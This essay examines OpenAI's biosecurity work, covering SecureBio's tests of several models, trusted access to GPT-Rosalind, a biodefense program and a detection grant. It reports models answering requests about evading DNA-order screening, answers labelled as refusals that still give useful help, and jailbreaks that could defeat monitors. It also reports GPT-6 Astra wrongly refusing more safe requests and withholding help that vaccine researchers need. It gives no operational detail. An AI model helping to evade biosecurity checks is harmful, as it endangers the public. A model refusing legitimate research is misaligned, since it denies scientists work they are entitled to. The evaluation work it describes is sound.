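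SecureBio found that the model usually kept to general ideas and withheld practical detail, but some apparent refusals still contained useful help. SecureBio thought this would probably limit uplift for novices but leave some for experienced people, who can do more with general direction. It did not test systematically for jailbreaks, so it could not say whether a determined user would get more help.

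GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Its largest gain over GPT-5.5 was about nine points, to 68%, on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The comparisons with experts are not decisive, because experts often answer only some of the questions on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI also uses SecureBio's virology questions as one of its own four tests, so the virology results don't independently confirm OpenAI's rating.

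SecureBio's results on safeguards are more informative. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release in June, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models SecureBio has tested refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests. Sol didn't necessarily give dangerous help a third of the time, because an answer that SecureBio doesn't count as a refusal may still be fairly harmless. But 66% was a weak result for a model rated High. GPT-6 Astra refused 83%, according to SecureBio figures that OpenAI published.

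SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is the clearest example of an outside test changing a model. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability. The model scored about 61% on the virology test, three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other knowledge tests.

SecureBio did find a problem with the model's own refusals. With the monitors off, an early version refused only 2% of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, whereas previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. With the monitors off, the updated model refused every request in the test.

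Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the monitors would have caught these requests. But a jailbreak could defeat the monitors, and OpenAI may turn them off for vetted institutions that have trusted access to fuller help. In either case, the model's own refusals would be the main remaining barrier. The correction shows that a few days of outside testing can find a fault OpenAI had not fixed. It is weaker evidence that the model would refuse other dangerous requests, because SecureBio confirmed the fix with the same test that had revealed the fault.

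SecureBio kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the models' full abilities. It aims to follow the AI Evaluator Forum's guidelines for transparent independent assessments, and it compared its GPT-6.2 work with a published standard. These practices make it harder for a developer to shape the results, but SecureBio still relies on OpenAI for early access. In its published account of the GPT-5.5 tests, SecureBio doesn't say who paid for them.

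### The cost to legitimate researchers

GPT-6 Astra's stronger refusals also led it to wrongly refuse more safe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In SecureBio's test, the share rose from 1% to almost 5%. In OpenAI's own test, it rose from about 1% to 2%, which the company called a slight regression. Both tests use selected prompts, so neither measures how often ordinary biologists are refused.

They also leave out much of the legitimate help that users lose, because OpenAI withholds some of it on purpose. Its monitors restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, for example, which a vaccine researcher might need as much as an attacker would. OpenAI says it errs on the side of caution for the general public, and it admits that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" that may catch valuable defensive work. It offers trusted access as a remedy, but the biology program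 is for vetted organizations, while the equivalent program for cybersecurity also accepts individuals. A qualified biologist without a suitable institution may therefore have no way to get the restricted help.

### Thin evidence, and the case against building the models

Some researchers doubt that the evidence justifies restrictions like these. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues from the AI developer Cohere and several academic institutions reviewed the existing studies and found them immature and often speculative. They argued that a claim that a model raises biological risk needs both a sound threat model, meaning an account of how someone would use the AI to cause harm, and a rigorous test of that account. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in lighter restrictions,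 but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

In its 2025 plan, OpenAI concedes part of this point by describing its assumptions as hard to test. The company has since built its analysis around three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It shares them only with selected outsiders, because publishing them could help an attacker. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents most scientists from checking the threat model.

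OpenAI could disclose more about its tests without that danger. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports against a list of what they should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23, so OpenAI was not unusually secretive.

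The critics are right that the evidence for novice uplift in the laboratory is weak, and Active Site's later trial strengthened their case. But "no immediate risk" was a judgment about the models of 2024, and OpenAI was preparing for later ones. The weak evidence justifies reviewing the restrictions regularly and running better trials, but not dropping the restrictions while models are improving quickly and the possible harm is so large.

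An objection from the other direction is that a company should not build models it expects to help people make biological weapons. OpenAI does not answer this directly in its plan. It points to benefits such as new drugs and better vaccines, and warns that other organizations may not take the same precautions. The benefits are a reason to build capable models, but not necessarily to offer them to everyone. The risk from other developers is a reason to invest in defenses outside AI, which OpenAI also proposes, but it doesn't show that building another powerful model makes anyone safer.

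Because OpenAI's framework lets development continue at the High capability level, the case for continuing depends on the safeguards. Even imperfect refusals could prevent most harm if a novice would need dozens of good answers and would lose the account after a few attempts, but not if one jailbreak works for a whole project. OpenAI uses its scenarios to test the safeguards against complete attempts of this kind, but its published biology results mostly cover individual responses and conversations.

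## From the July 2025 summit to a biodefense program

OpenAI can restrict only its own models, so someone ChatGPT refuses could turn to a less cautious developer's model. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that capable biological AI could become widely available while tools for synthesizing biological material were getting easier to obtain. It therefore called for defenses that don't depend on which model an attacker uses, such as checks on DNA orders and systems that detect new pathogens early.

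Many of these defenses would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if AI uplift turns out to be small. The difficulty is building them in time. After the release of ChatGPT agent, the AI newsletter Transformer complained in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* that society was moving too slowly on measures such as screening DNA orders.

### The summit and two investments

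OpenAI held a biodefense summit in July 2025 for a select group of government researchers and nongovernmental organizations. The company wanted to discuss dual-use risks, explore how its models could speed up research, and form closer partnerships with the US and allied governments. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, participants explored biodefense uses of OpenAI's models and, to some extent, ways to reduce dual-use risks. OpenAI does not appear to have published any proceedings or commitments from the summit, so outsiders can't tell which of the company's later projects, if any, came out of it.

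OpenAI had predicted that biosecurity would become a profitable sector and promised to help it grow. In October 2025, the start-up Valthos raised $30 million to build AI systems that quickly analyze biological sequences and update medicines in response. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats* attributes the whole sum to OpenAI, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* lists Lux Capital and Founders Fund as investors alongside the OpenAI Startup Fund.

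In November, OpenAI led a $15 million seed round for Red Queen Bio, its partner in the GPT-5 cloning experiment. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* lists Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures as other investors. Red Queen Bio plans to map the biological threats that AI could make possible and to develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, before anyone needs them.

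These investments give OpenAI a financial interest in selling protection against a danger that its own models may increase. This interest doesn't make the products less useful, but it is a reason to want independent evidence of how large the danger is and how well the products work.

### GPT-Rosalind and trusted access

OpenAI had also promised in June 2025 to give vetted institutions its most helpful models. It began to do so on 16 April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model for biology and drug discovery (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The model is named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA.

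GPT-Rosalind outperformed GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. It improved most notably at designing the DNA and enzymes for molecular cloning. Mistakes at this step had stopped many of Active Site's novices, so a better model could help a novice as well as a professional. That possibility supports OpenAI's decision to limit access.

In another test, OpenAI and the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics used unpublished RNA sequences that the model could not have seen in training. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does. This comparison favors the model unless the experts also had ten attempts.

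At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide during 2026 and ended the model's research preview in September. In October it introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Laboratories at US universities can now apply without a large corporate contract.

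OpenAI's *Request access* lists the conditions for the research preview. An organization had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, make a named person accountable for safety, and have procedures for reporting misconduct and preventing misuse by insiders. It could give access only to people with an approved need, and whoever submitted the application had to show government identification.

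In June 2026, the Miami Herald objected that OpenAI had not published its vetting standards or a full list of partners. The first complaint is a little too strong, because the broad conditions were public. But they don't show how strictly OpenAI applies them, which matters more for safety than their wording.

OpenAI now has two levels of access, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier covers frontier biology and requires additional approval. Some organizations in that tier can also use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

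OpenAI gives Research organizations, which it trusts most, the strongest model and monitors their users less strictly than Discovery users. This is reasonable if the vetting works, but if it fails, a malicious employee or a stolen account at a Research organization could do more harm than one at a Discovery organization.

### What Rosalind Biodefense offers

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026 to apply the model to defense. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company sponsors developers building defensive tools. It also extended access to selected US and allied government partners with approved public-health or biodefense missions.

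Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies anywhere in the world can apply to be sponsored developers. Those accepted get free access to GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's API and support in launching their tools. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants to explain why their project needs AI, what would count as success and how they will work responsibly. OpenAI gives priority to teams with a clear plan for sharing their results.

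The early partners work on different stages of an outbreak:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do, which could help it catch new designs that match no known threat.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, combines AI with simulations and experiments to design and evaluate countermeasures.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to speed up the screening of modified enzymes for treatments.
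- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) works on developing vaccines faster, including for an Ebola outbreak that was under way at the launch.

OpenAI's general terms may limit what some of these partners can build. Organizations can use GPT-Rosalind for internal research, but not in products that serve outside customers. A DNA-screening company could therefore use the model to improve its software but could not run customers' orders through it. OpenAI mentions no exception for biodefense partners, although it wants the program to produce working tools. The restriction has a safety benefit, since a public product could give strangers indirect access to the model.

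OpenAI also forbids partners to use the model for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The ban includes planning and troubleshooting such research. OpenAI uses the definition in a US executive order, or in whatever US framework replaces it, so a change in US policy could alter what its partners abroad may do.

OpenAI can narrow or revoke an organization's access, and it expects organizations to promptly remove users who should no longer have it. Revoking access prevents further help but can't take back what someone has already learned, so it is a weaker protection than careful vetting at the start.

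### The June 2026 action plan

Six days after the launch, OpenAI published a broader plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), with five actions:

1. Equip defenders through trusted access. Rosalind Biodefense is an early part of this, and a separate route for governments limits the model to authorized users and defined missions.
2. Accelerate medical countermeasures. OpenAI will concentrate on projects whose partners can check the model's suggestions and turn them into scientific progress.
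3. Build early warning systems. AI would look for unusual patterns in genetic, medical, agricultural and environmental data, in support of existing surveillance agencies.
4. Strengthen diagnostics, preparedness and response. This includes outbreak modeling and emergency exercises, as well as physical measures such as cleaner air and better respiratory protection.
5. Measure impact, risk and resilience. OpenAI will study both how its models could be misused and whether they improve defenses, and will publish general findings where it considers this safe.

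Vetted access has advanced the most since June 2025, from a policy that OpenAI was still developing to a working program. Early detection has become one of the five actions. In 2025, OpenAI listed stronger synthesis screening first among the defenses it wanted outside AI, but its 2026 plan mentions screening only briefly. Fourth Eon is working on screening, and Foxxe Labs' *AI Giants Unite on Biosecurity* reports that OpenAI joined other AI companies in a letter to Congress about the misuse of synthetic DNA. Still, screening deserved its own action because it can stop an attacker from buying physical material, whichever model gave the advice.

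OpenAI sets no budget, deadline or numerical target for any of the five actions. It says its work should be judged by outcomes such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures, but without targets or deadlines nobody could show that it had failed. OpenAI also wants governments to do much of the work by funding testing, improving procurement and supporting manufacturing. This is realistic, since an AI company can't run a public-health system, but it means OpenAI could do everything it promised without making the world noticeably safer.

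Six months after the launch, no results from users of Rosalind Biodefense seem to have appeared. The model has produced leads in other fields. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) describes how nearly 2,000 copies of the model, working as agents, analyzed the effects of disrupting 1,947 genes in mouse brains. Scientists still have to test the model's proposed explanations in the laboratory. The work shows that the model can analyze a large dataset quickly, which would be useful in an outbreak, but it doesn't show that the model has improved biodefense.

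### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million in 2026 for outbreak detection. SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as wastewater or a nasal swab. Because no one has to choose in advance which pathogens to look for, the method could detect an engineered pathogen that appears on no list of known threats.

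SecureBio's *Building a three-day early warning* describes the main goal as shortening the whole process from fourteen days to three. The money will also pay for collecting samples more widely and validating the system further.

In eleven days, the number of people infected would grow almost sevenfold if infections doubled every four days, and would roughly triple if they doubled every week. The system must still detect the pathogen in its samples, and an early alarm helps only if health authorities act on it.

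Jeff Kaufman, who works on the detection project, discussed the idea with an OpenAI employee in May 2025. His colleagues mainly responded that OpenAI could start by not making such dangerous models. Kaufman thought this was fair in many ways. He supports the grant because other companies would keep advancing even if OpenAI stopped, but he has three worries about it.

One concern is that SecureBio, which also tests OpenAI's models, might soften its criticism in the hope of more money. Kaufman answers that the grant goes to SecureBio's detection division, which has separate leadership and budgets from the division that evaluates AI. He says the grant gives neither OpenAI nor the Foundation formal control over what SecureBio says. He also points out that SecureBio published its criticism of GPT-5.5's apparent refusals in April 2026, while the Foundation was still deciding on the grant.

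This is good evidence that nobody suppressed an inconvenient finding. In December, after the grant, SecureBio also reported the fault it had found in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, though OpenAI had fixed it by then, which made publishing less awkward for the company. Neither case rules out the gradual drift toward generosity that Kaufman considers the real danger, because softer wording or a test that nobody runs leaves little trace.

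Separate divisions also don't address a more direct conflict of interest, which Kaufman acknowledges. Developers typically pay for SecureBio's evaluations of their models, and OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 tests. One critic replied that disclosing these payments doesn't make them harmless, and that multi-year funding would give evaluators more independence than payment per job. That would help, but an evaluator might still want the funding renewed, so money from a pool that no single developer controls would be better.

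Kaufman also worries that developers might relax their safeguards if they believed society was better protected. He expects this effect to be small compared with the legal, reputational and moral pressure on companies, and stresses that the grant covers only one of several routes to large-scale biological harm. He adds that treating the worry as decisive would imply that people should make the world more dangerous to frighten companies into acting.

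He is right that this would be absurd, and that the worry is no reason to turn down a warning system. He offers less support for his belief that outside pressure will keep safeguards strong. OpenAI's framework is somewhat reassuring because its High level depends on what a model can do, not on how well society could respond to an attack, but the company wrote those rules and is revising them.

Kaufman's largest concern is that OpenAI could use the grant as political cover to deflect pressure for costlier steps. The Foundation, which made the grant, is a separate organization, but its board is almost identical to OpenAI's. The grant is also small relative to the Foundation's wealth. The Miami Herald reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which would make the Foundation's stake worth more than $200 billion. The grant is less than 0.01% of that, although the Foundation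 can't easily spend shares in a private company.

Kaufman responds by asking people to reject the excuse, keep pressing OpenAI and other developers to slow down, and push for regulation. He considers regulation especially important because no company gains by slowing down alone. This is sensible advice, but it depends on people outside SecureBio, and nothing in the grant makes them more likely to follow it.
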